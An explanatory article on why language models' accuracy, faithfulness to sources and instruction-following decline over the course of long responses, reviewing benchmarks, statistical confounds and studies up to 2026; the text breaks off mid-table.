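# Why the quality of a long AI response declines from beginning to end

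## What a decline by position is, and what can be mistaken for one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often make more mistakes late in a long response than early in it. They state more false facts, miss more of the user's instructions and, on some evidence, follow their safety training less reliably. Position-dependent decline is a drop in the quality of individual facts, sentences or steps over the course of a single response. Several other things produce a similar downward curve, and researchers measuring the decline spend much of their effort ruling them out.

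### How a model writes a long response

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 4,000 tokens make about 2,600 English words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation. The prompt and everything written so far make up the context, so the 2,000th token depends on the 1,999 before it, including any errors in them. In ordinary use the model cannot go back and delete a token, so it can only write a correction later in the text.

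Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design built around a mechanism called attention. For each new token, attention gives every token in the context a weight and mixes their information in proportion to those weights. The weights add up to one, however long the context is.

Most of a model's training is predicting the next token in text that people wrote. The model always predicts from the true preceding text, even where it would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model the same way on example responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model writes whole responses of its own, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models get a lot of reinforcement learning and write out long reasoning before they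 answer.

### Position, length and the perfect run

Suppose a model writes a list of 100 entries, a program marks each entry right or wrong, and a researcher repeats this over many prompts. The accuracy by position is the share of right entries at each line, across all the prompts. A decline by position means only that this accuracy falls as the line number increases.

A researcher could instead ask for lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 lines and compare their average accuracy. If the average drops as the lists get longer, the late lines may be worse than the early ones, or the model may do worse from line 1 when asked for a longer list. The researcher can't distinguish these two causes from the averages alone.

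*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy depended on both a word's position in the answer and the total length of the text. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, received meaningless strings of words and a table of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. A program checked all 642,430 replacements. Within any one answer, accuracy stayed level for a while and then fell. Once it began to fall, each doubling of the word's position cut the odds of a correct replacement by a factor of about 14. Accuracy at the start of the answer was the same for texts of 41 to 320 words. Beyond that, each doubling of the length cut the odds at the start by a factor of four to six, but made almost no difference deep in the answer. The text to be rewritten was in the prompt, so longer answers always came with longer inputs, and some of the length effect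 may come from reading the longer input rather than writing the longer answer.

The chance that a whole output contains no errors falls with length, even when accuracy does not decline by position. If each entry in a list has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a list of 100 entries has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no errors, and a list of 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. Yet the 100th entry is as reliable as the first, and the average accuracy is 99% at any length.

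Error counts can be misread in the same way. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions in model-written stories increase roughly linearly with the length of the story. A constant number of errors per page would produce the same pattern. If anything, linear growth is slower than expected, because a contradiction needs two passages and the number of pairs of passages grows with the square of the length.

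### The constant-error baseline

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines these ideas exactly. Step accuracy is the share of attempts in which the model carries out a given step correctly, whether or not it made mistakes earlier. (Tests of agents often use the hazard rate instead, which is the chance of failing at a step given no earlier failure.) Task accuracy is the share of attempts with no mistake up to a given step. Horizon length is the step at which task accuracy falls below a set level, usually 50%.

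A formula links them under two assumptions: step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never repairs an error. Yann LeCun's argument that compounding errors doom autoregressive models uses similar assumptions. Write p for step accuracy and s for the chosen success rate. The chance of H correct steps in a row is p to the power H, and the horizon is the H at which this equals s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

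H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5 this is −0.6931 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Chance of 100 steps without error | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon roughly ten times longer. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is such a cut, but it would look negligible on a test of single questions, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

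The formula is useful as a null hypothesis because it describes how a model that does not get worse would perform. Sinha and colleagues tested models against it with a deliberately dull task. Each model got a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. It then received one word per turn and had to keep a running total of the corresponding numbers. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

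The accuracy of individual turns shows the decline, since it started near 100% and fell as the task went on. The horizon of 15 does not show this by itself, because a constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would give the same horizon. A study that reports only whole-task success therefore can't show whether accuracy fell during the task.

### Confounds

Harder prompts tend to get longer responses, which is enough to make accuracy appear to decline with position even if it doesn't decline within any response. Suppose half the prompts are easy and get ten-sentence answers in which 90% of sentences are right, and the other half are hard and get thirty-sentence answers in which 70% are right. Accuracy is flat within every answer. But if we average across the answers at each position, accuracy is 80% for the first ten sentences and 70% from the eleventh on, because only the answers to hard prompts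 are that long.

One solution is to compare the early and late parts of the same response. Another is to express position as a fraction of each response's length, so that every response contributes to the whole curve. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) plots its results this way. The drawback is that "60% of the way through" may be the sixth entry in one response and the six-hundredth in another.

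Reasoning models tend to write more on harder problems. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and found that the models wrote more on the problems they more often got wrong. They therefore compared short and long attempts only on problems that had both. On the easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 95% of its short attempts and 72% of its long ones. But on the harder problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its short attempts and 45% of its long ones. Difficulty doesn't always increase length, however. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that average length mostly rises and then falls as questions get easier, so the hardest questions may get shorter answers than slightly easier ones.

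Even among responses to the same prompt, longer ones can be wrong more often because an early mistake made them long, rather than because quality fell as they went on. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that the longer ones were less often right. A reading of examples suggested that the model typically made a serious mistake early, such as choosing the wrong approach, and then wrote at length without recovering. In most of the wrong responses, the chance of success had already dropped markedly by the time a fifth of the text was written.

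Later material may also be harder. A proof's difficult step may come near the end, and a biography may cover an obscure late career after a famous early one. Even the steps of the running total above are not quite equally hard, since the total is typically about ten times larger after 100 steps than after one. Translation allows a control for difficulty, because the same sentence can also be given to a system that translates it without the rest of the document. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) used some 6,000 English sentences from 203 Wikipedia articles, each with nine French machine translations. Some translations came from language models that translated the whole document in one pass, and others from older systems that worked sentence by sentence. Subtracting the older systems' scores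 on a sentence removes most of the effect of that sentence's difficulty. The remaining decline was statistically real but negligible in practice. These documents average only about 30 sentences, so the result is weak evidence about outputs of thousands of steps.

The judge can also distort the measurement. People rarely check long outputs by hand and usually have another language model judge them instead. If errors make up 10% of the text throughout, and the judge catches 60% of them on the first page but 90% on the last, the reported error rate rises from 6% to 9%. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, measured this kind of bias by planting false or harmful statements in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. As a judge, GPT-4o generally did worse on longer responses and missed more of the errors planted in the middle. A smaller model that outputs only a score was best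 at catching errors near the end. Depending on the judge, this bias can create the appearance of a decline or hide a real one. A judge's scores can also be far off overall. Kutomanov reports that Harada and colleagues found a judge model gave a score of 0.657 on prompts with ten instructions, where a program's check gave 0.213.

Programs that compare an output with a single correct answer don't need a judge, but they can make one slip look like a long decline. If a model skips line 40 of 100 and then continues without error, a program that matches line by line marks everything from line 40 onward as wrong. Amit and colleagues used this strict matching on more than 50 models and found them more accurate early in the output than late. Realigning the outputs first changed the results on some tasks, but they kept strict matching because they considered it more realistic. *Degradation of Language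 Models under Controlled Load* (2026) instead counts losing one's place and writing a wrong word as separate errors, which seems safer for measuring decline by position.

### Two neighbouring effects

"Lost in the middle" is a finding about where information sits in the input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last. With the document in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents at all. Those models are long out of date, but the difference between position in the input and position in the response still matters. The answers were short and only the input changed, so the experiment didn't measure whether quality declines over a long response. Researchers long studied long inputs more than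 long outputs. Of 104 papers on long contexts at the main 2024 conferences, Wu and colleagues counted two that dealt specifically with long outputs.

Decline over a conversation is more like decline within a response, because the model's earlier replies are in its context, but the user also keeps adding new text. In one test that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images for up to 20 turns while rules about the form of the answers accumulated. The share of rules followed fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised it by 22 points on average, so much of the difficulty was in finding the rules again. Accuracy can also rise before it falls. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), where models received a question piece by piece, the accuracy of successive attempts rose from 34% to 51% by the sixth and then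 fell to 26% by the tenth.

The work of agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, falls between a single long response and a conversation. Their outputs alternate with search results, error messages and other text they did not write. The running-total test has the same form, with a new word arriving before every step.

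## Factual accuracy within long answers and summaries

Unlike a column of sums, a biography or summary has no single correct version that a program can compare it with. Researchers therefore split the text into separate claims and check each one to find where the factual errors fall.

### Scoring a text one fact at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method that later studies build on. An atomic fact is a short statement containing one piece of information. "She was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: her birthplace, her profession and her prizes. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because they are often partly right. When ChatGPT wrote biographies, its average sentence contained 4.4 atomic facts, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A person or a program checks each fact against a chosen source,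 such as Wikipedia, and the result is the response's factual precision:

factual precision = facts that the source supports / all facts in the response

Omissions don't affect the score, so a response consisting of three safe facts can get 100%.

Paid annotators scored biographies that three AI systems wrote about 183 people. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity AI, which could search the web. For all three systems, facts later in the biographies were less likely to be correct, even though the biographies averaged only about 110 to 155 words. Min and colleagues suggested that this was probably because biographies open with facts such as nationality and profession, which are more common in the training data, and because early errors lead to later ones. They didn't test either explanation, and the systems are now outdated.

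### Summaries that get worse at the end

How common a fact is in the training data should matter less in a summary, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. Researchers judge summaries by their faithfulness, which is how well the source document supports them, and often call an unsupported statement a hallucination.

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested four small models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. The models were asked to summarise Wikipedia text of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, either in 100 to 200 words or at greater length. The longer summaries were meant to be up to 30% of the source's length, or 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest sources, but they often fell well short of the target. For sources of 7,000 tokens, the target was at least 1,400 words, and the four models' averages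 ranged from 751 to 925 words. The researchers also excluded some long summaries because they repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, which may have removed some of the worst endings.

To score a summary, they had Llama 3.1 8B split each sentence into atomic facts. A second model, which estimates whether one text implies another, compared every fact with each part of the source, and the fact kept its highest score. They then divided the summary into five equal bins and averaged the scores in each. Their measure of decline, called sensitivity, is the average of the first four bins minus the last bin, in hundredths:

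sensitivity = 100 × [(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄) / 4 − b₅]

A positive sensitivity means that the last fifth is worse than the rest. In the main results table, Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token sources fall from 0.76 in the first bin to 0.61 in the last, a sensitivity of 10.8. But an appendix table lists the same figures for GPT-4o mini at all eight source lengths. In that table, Llama falls from 0.74 to 0.67, a sensitivity of 9.0, which matches another appendix table, so the main table is probably mislabelled. Llama declines in both sets of figures, but less in the appendix.

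Averaging the appendix figures over the eight source lengths gives these sensitivities:

| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Mistral's short summaries decline, but its long summaries show almost no decline on average. The exception is at 8,000 tokens, where the last bin of the long summaries was 5.5 points below the others.

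Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is more severe in long summaries, but these averages show that for only two of the four models. They also plotted faithfulness by sentence number, and it fell below 0.6 by about the 45th sentence. But only the longest summaries have a 45th sentence, so the start and end of the plot may be based on different sets of summaries. In a separate check by GPT-4, Llama's long summaries scored between 79% and 87% for overall faithfulness at every source length, with no downward trend, even though the requested summary length grew eightfold.

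Distance from the start does not easily explain the decline in the short summaries. GPT-4o mini's summaries of 7,000-token sources averaged 172 words, so the last fifth is about 35 words, or a sentence or two. Something about endings may be lowering the score.

### Are the late errors false statements?

Closing remarks may be one reason accuracy falls towards the end of a long answer. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to summarise what a set of two to ten documents contained on a particular topic, and the models answered in bullet points. A bullet counted as correct if it matched one of the points the documents were known to contain, and as a hallucination if it matched none.

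In all five models, accuracy rose over the first three bullets and then fell, however many documents the models received. The researchers read the summaries and found that the first bullets were often broad opening statements, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish with one or two general takeaways. A takeaway matches no particular point in the documents, so it counts as a hallucination even when it is true. The researchers also sorted the errors among more than 700 bullets by type. In the news summaries, most errors were uninformative, redundant or off-topic bullets, and fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors. Cutting every summary to its first five bullets worked better than three more complex filters, but it improved the combined score for accuracy and coverage by only 0.4 to 2.5 points.

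The scoring method of Yang and colleagues may have a similar bias. It searches the source for a part that implies each fact, and there may be no such part for a closing sentence about the whole article. Their results on other kinds of document are consistent with this. Llama's average sensitivity on long summaries was 5.4 for government reports, 6.0 for scientific papers from arXiv and 8.2 for medical papers from PubMed, and it was never negative at any source length. But the first bin was often low as well. For government reports of 4,000 tokens, the five bins were 0.76, 0.86, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.77. General remarks at both ends would produce this shape, but a steady loss of accuracy would not. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that hallucinations also become more frequent later in descriptions of images.

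Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries to test whether summaries naturally become less faithful towards the end. They chose news articles of about 2,000 tokens with unusually long reference summaries. The faithfulness scores of the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final part, so the decline isn't inherent to summarising. But the test is less informative about closing remarks, because the human summaries are lists of highlights from news sites, and such lists don't usually end with a general conclusion.

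Yang and colleagues also averaged the attention weights for the first, middle and last sentences of the summaries. In Llama, the average for the last sentence was nearly four times that for the other two, while in Mistral all three were similar. They interpret this as a shift of attention away from the source and towards the model's own text, and report that attention became more concentrated on generated text as the output grew in every model except Mistral. This evidence is only correlational, because they didn't alter the attention weights to see whether faithfulness changed, and it depends heavily on Mistral as the one exception.

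### Four remedies

Yang and colleagues then tried four existing methods on Llama's summaries of 7,000-token sources.

- BooookScore splits the source into chunks of 2,048 tokens, summarises each one and merges the results.
- MInference skips part of the attention calculation so that the model can process long inputs faster.
- LongWriter is a version of Llama with extra training on long outputs.
- AdaCAD changes how the software picks each token, favouring tokens that the source makes more likely.

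| Method | First bin | Last bin | Average of five bins | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 10.3 |
| BooookScore | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 15.8 |

Summarising in chunks nearly removed the decline. Yang and colleagues note that this avoids the original task, because the model never has to write a long text directly from a long source.

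AdaCAD made the first four bins of the summary more faithful and left the last bin unchanged. Its sensitivity score worsened from 10.3 to 15.8 because the gap between the ending and the rest grew. Its average over the whole summary is the same as BooookScore's. A user who reads the entire summary would have no reason to prefer the unmodified model, though AdaCAD doesn't help someone who relies on the ending.

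LongWriter's result is better than its sensitivity suggests. Its summaries averaged 3,291 words, compared with 834 for unmodified Llama, so their last fifth began around word 2,600. That part was still more faithful than the last fifth of Llama's much shorter summaries, though LongWriter's fourth bin was lower, at 0.63. Small differences in the table mean little, since unmodified Llama scores 0.74 in the first bin here and 0.78 in the appendix for sources of the same kind and length.

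### Five questions in one answer

Questions with short, known answers avoid the problem of vague closing remarks. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) introduces SLAQ, a test built from 600 Wikipedia articles, half widely read and half obscure. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five factual questions and one long question asking for the same five facts in order. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the long question and each short question separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers and agreed with a human marker on 92% of the short ones and 94.8% of the long ones.

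In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first requested fact to 30.1% on the fifth, or about five percentage points per question. A missing fact counted as an error, so a model that skipped the last questions would score lower on them without stating anything false.

The separate short questions could show whether position is responsible. If models answer the fifth question as well as the first when each is asked alone, the decline in the long answers must come from the long format. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had the data for this comparison, but they report only average accuracy across the short questions, not accuracy at each position. They also don't report shuffling the order of the questions. The fifth question may be harder than the first, since o3-mini could have started with the most prominent fact in each article and then moved on to details.

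The first questions were probably easier than average, which would explain at least part of the 21-point fall. Most models got 30% to 50% of the short questions right, and nearly all did worse in the long format. Yet accuracy on the first question in the long answers was 51.3%, above the typical average for short questions. How much of the fall is due to position is unknown.

In nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts got the same mark in both formats, and more facts were wrong both times than right both times. Most errors in the long answers were therefore on questions the same model also got wrong when they were asked separately. In four of the smaller models, the researchers also compared which internal components mattered for each answer. The components used in the two formats overlapped somewhat more for facts the model got right in both than for facts it got right in only one (0.316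 against 0.272). This is evidence that models sometimes retrieve a fact differently in the two formats, but it doesn't show that position is the reason.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report an effect they call momentum. The more facts in a row a model had just got right, the more likely it was to get the next one right. The chance rose from 30% with no such run to 57% after four correct facts. Runs of errors had the opposite effect, with accuracy falling from 45% to 24% after three in a row. The researchers interpret this as errors cascading through an answer and successes reinforcing each other.

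But runs like these appear even when no answer affects another. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on half the topics and 20% on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 50%. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly one the model knows well, so its chance of answering the next question correctly is about 80%. After three errors, the topic is almost certainly one it knows badly, and the chance is about 21%. This hypothetical model shows more momentum than the real ones, even though its answers don't influence each other. SLAQ mixes popular and obscure topics by design, so some of this effect is bound to be present in its results. To isolate the influence of earlier answers, researchers would have to change those answers while keeping the topic and the next question fixed.

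### Evidence from newer models

All these results come from small or older models. Yang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini, Belem and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and no model in SLAQ had more than 12 billion parameters. No comparable results appear to exist for the frontier models of late 2026. Recent papers still rely on the older results. For example, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites work from 2020 to 2025 to support the claim that later statements in a response are more often hallucinated.

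Two studies from 2026 come closer. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were recent at the time. They found that accuracy is higher early in the output, but they pooled the results of all the models, so the finding doesn't show how much the strongest ones decline. The tasks were also mechanical, such as multiplying matrices or replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, and required little factual knowledge.

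*Lost in Stories* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models on stories with a target length of 8,000 to 10,000 words. It measured whether each story contradicted itself. This is similar to measuring faithfulness, except that the source is the model's own earlier text. GPT-5's stories averaged about 9,000 words and contained roughly one detected contradiction per 88,000 words. GPT-4o's stories averaged only 1,241 words but contained about six times as many detected contradictions per word.

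For the seven types of error whose positions the study reports, the contradicting passage came on average between 12% and 49% of the way through the story, depending on the type. This is earlier than chance would predict, because if the two passages of a contradiction fell at random, the later one would be on average two-thirds of the way through. Either the models contradicted themselves less as the stories went on, or the judge missed more of the late contradictions. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since in a check with 1,000 planted errors, the judge found 55% and two professional novelists found only 17%.

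## Instruction-following within long outputs

A researcher can test instruction-following late in a long text without knowing what every sentence should contain. The researcher asks a model for a long series of numbered sections and sets a requirement for one of them, such as an art gallery on floor 11 of a skyscraper, then checks whether the output puts the gallery there. Moving the requirement to floor 80 tests the same ability later in the text. A gallery is no harder to describe on floor 80 than on floor 11, so this also avoids the problem of later material being harder.

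### How LongGenBench works

Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, asked models for four kinds of document: a year's diary, a year's menus, a skyscraper described floor by floor and a city described block by block. The short version has 52 weekly entries or 100 floors or blocks, and should run to about 16,000 tokens. The long version has daily entries or at least 300 floors or blocks, for about 32,000 tokens. Each prompt includes five single instructions, one range instruction and one periodic instruction, at random places:

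- A single instruction applies to one section, such as a law firm on floor 54.
- A range instruction applies to a run of sections, such as a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9.
- A periodic instruction applies at regular intervals, such as a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th.

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each relevant section separately and judged whether it met the requirement. Its judgments matched human ones in all 300 cases the researchers checked. It never judged a long text, so the fact that models are worse at judging long texts shouldn't affect the results.

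A requirement can fail because the model wrote the section wrongly or because it never wrote the section at all. Three scores help to separate these cases (STIC stands for "specific task instruction completion"):

completion rate = sections written / sections requested

STIC-1 = requirements met / requirements that fall in written sections

STIC-2 = requirements met / all requirements

### A worked example: a park in every tenth block

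Suppose a prompt asks for 100 city blocks and requires a park in every tenth one, which makes ten requirements. Three models place the first four parks correctly and then fail in different ways. Model A writes the remaining 60 blocks without a park. Model B puts each remaining park one block late. Model C stops writing after block 40.

| Model | Blocks written | Blocks with a park | Completion rate | STIC-1 | STIC-2 |
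|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (forgets) | 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| B (miscounts) | 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 51, 61, 71, 81, 91 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| C (stops early) | 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40% | 100% | 40% |

All three models have the same STIC-2 score, even though model C made no mistakes in what it wrote. The completion rate and STIC-1 distinguish model C from the other two, but no score distinguishes forgetting from miscounting, because the judge checks only the ten blocks that should have a park and never reads block 51. Counting parks anywhere in the text would show the difference, since model A wrote four and model B wrote nine. The difference matters for measuring decline because model B made one mistake and otherwise followed the rule.

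LongGenBench's overall score multiplies the completion rate by STIC-2, so it penalises missing sections twice. Models A and B would get 40%, and model C would get 16%.

### Scores and decline along the output

Wu and colleagues report scores for 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These seven include the strongest:

| Model | Completion rate, short / long | STIC-1, short / long | STIC-2, short / long |
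|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% / – | 34.8% / – | 33.4% / – |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% / – | 42.9% / – | 24.4% / – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% / 63.1% | 34.4% / 43.3% | 29.2% / 26.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 94.3% / 66.2% | 29.7% / 34.4% | 27.1% / 21.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% / 60.5% | 34.4% / 36.3% | 27.2% / 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% / 77.6% | 23.4% / 28.9% | 22.0% / 20.6% |
| Phi-3.5 8x7B | 26.9% / 7.4% | 46.4% / 62.9% | 11.3% / 6.0% |

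The two OpenAI models could write at most 16,000 tokens, so they have no scores on the long version. GPT-4o followed instructions better than GPT-4o mini in the sections it wrote, but it often gave only a few sample sections instead of the whole document, so its STIC-2 is lower.

Wu and colleagues also plotted adherence by position in the output. Models followed the early instructions fairly well, then did worse after about 4,000 tokens, and worse still as the text approached 16,000. If each floor of the skyscraper takes the minimum 150 words, 4,000 tokens cover roughly the first 17 to 20 floors. In one failed diary, the model placed events correctly in weeks 6 and 7 but had lost track of the timeline by week 15. Single instructions were the easiest, range instructions slightly harder and periodic ones much harder. To follow a periodic instruction such as "every four weeks starting from week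 10", the model has to work out where it applies as well as remember it.

The description of these curves doesn't make clear whether unwritten sections count as failures. If they do, early stopping alone would make a curve fall. Early stopping can't explain much of any fall for GPT-4o mini, which wrote 97% of its sections, but it could explain a good deal of one for Qwen2 72B, which wrote 66% on the long version.

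All 11 models that attempted both versions had a higher average STIC-1 on the long one, meaning they followed instructions more reliably in the sections they wrote. STIC-2 fell for ten of the 11 because they left more sections unwritten. But STIC-1 favors models that stop early, since it counts only their early sections. Phi-3.5 8x7B has the highest STIC-1 in the table, 62.9%, but wrote only 7.4% of the document. Instruction-following could therefore still decline over the course of each output, despite the higher averages.

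Some of the sections that models did write added little new. About 45% of the long outputs were markedly repetitive, even where the dates or places should have led to varied events.

### Five hundred sections

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VOLTBench, a benchmark in which models must write between five and 500 sections and up to 100,000 words. It mainly measures length volatility, which is how much the length of the output varies when a model gets the same prompt several times. It also tests whether models follow instructions for particular sections. Randomly chosen sections must each begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword or follow a given theme.

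Most models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, met these constraints in documents of up to 50 sections. Beyond 100 sections, the number of correct sections levelled off even for the best models. In the 500-section task, 100 sections carried constraints, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

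These results show how adherence varies with the length requested, not with position within one output. They also don't distinguish wrong sections from missing ones. A model would get about 40 of the 100 constrained sections right if it wrote the first 200 of 500 sections perfectly and then stopped, or if it wrote all 500 but ignored 60% of the constraints.

Other results from the same benchmark suggest that missing sections account for much of the shortfall. When the prompt asked for 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average, Llama 3.1 8B about four and DeepSeek-V3 about 21. No model completed a task of more than 50 sections as instructed. Some stopped early with a polite closing remark. One wrote chapters 1 to 10 of a story and then jumped to chapter 40. Another wrote 18 normal chapters before its sentences broke down, and by chapter 21 it was repeating strings of words such as "greatly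 esteemed".

Models may stop early because they saw few long responses in training, but stopping doesn't prove that they can't continue. He et al. changed the software that picks each token so that the model couldn't end its response before the last section. Once a section had reached its target length, the software also made the next section's title more likely. On the 100-section task, these changes raised the average output of Qwen2.5 7B from 445 words to 15,651. A judge model gave the stories the same quality score as before, 86.7%, but that score covers the whole text, and a judge could easily miss faults near the end of 15,000 words.

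Early stopping seems to matter less on the mechanical tasks that Amit and colleagues gave to newer models. They calculated the share of written items that were correct and the share of required items that were correct, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.98. The measures would have diverged if many models had written accurate but unfinished answers.

### More instructions at once

VOLTBench's longer tasks also contain more constraints, from one in the shortest to 100 in the longest, and adding instructions lowers adherence even when the output stays short.

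In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. A program checked each essay against every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, the other four models followed them all in at most 2% of essays.

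Part of this drop occurs because an essay succeeds only if it follows every rule, which becomes less likely as rules are added. If the rules are independent, a 94% success rate with 10 rules means that each rule has about a 99.4% chance of being followed. At that rate, about 60% of essays with 80 rules would still be perfect. None of Claude Sonnet 5's were, so the model must also have followed each rule less reliably. The essays were short, so the text's position in a long output can't be the cause, but fitting dozens of required words into a short essay may be difficult in itself.

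The same arithmetic applies to small numbers of rules. In *When Instructions Multiply*, a 2025 paper on following several instructions at once, GPT-4o received 15 kinds of instruction one at a time and followed them about 90% of the time on average. At that rate, it would follow ten instructions together only about a third of the time, even if they didn't interfere with each other.

The number of rules also affected accuracy in Kutomanov's word-replacement experiment, separately from position in the answer. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

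Whether a model follows an instruction can also depend on where the instruction appears in the prompt. If a prompt lists its requirements in the order in which the output must meet them, those that apply late in the output also come late in the list, so the effects of the two positions are hard to tell apart. Shuffling the list would separate them. The effect of list position differs between models. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models were more likely to follow constraints that came later in the list, unlike Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent pattern across models in lists of up to ten instructions.

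### One rule over a coding session

Another way to remove the effect of adding instructions is to give one rule that applies throughout the output. McMillan (2026) did this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. Such agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. McMillan's file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) The rule is very easy to follow, and a program can easily check it. Without the rule, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions.

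The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, with three Claude models, two codebases and five tasks. McMillan tested planned combinations of four factors: the length of the instruction file (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in it, the number of instruction files and whether another file contradicted the rule. None had a detectable effect on compliance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the main codebase, compliance stayed between 60% and 68% at every file length and rule position.

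A function's position in the session had the largest effect on compliance. Each function had 5.6% lower odds of complying than the one before it (odds ratio 0.944, 95% confidence interval 0.937 to 0.951). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 75% compliance means odds of 3. Ten functions later, the odds would be 3 × 0.944^10, or about 1.7, which is 63% compliance. The statistical model gave each session and task its own overall level of compliance, which reduces the risk that long, difficult sessions make compliance appear to decline when it doesn't.

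The narrow confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data rather than setting out to test it. The pattern also varied greatly among the three tasks that involved many functions. The odds fell by 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard and by 4.5% when it reworked a sidebar, but showed no overall trend when it added a login system. The interval describes the average for these tasks, and other tasks could give quite a different average.

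The decline was also uneven. About two-thirds of the sessions with the rule in force on the main codebase contained at least one omission, and half of those had their first by the fourth function. After the first omission, the agent still complied 55% of the time, so it hadn't dropped the rule entirely. Compliance appeared to recover late in the sessions, mostly because the agent was then writing more page and layout files, where it nearly always complied.

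McMillan therefore also looked at one kind of file, the components that make up a user interface. The figures are the share of functions that complied:

| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
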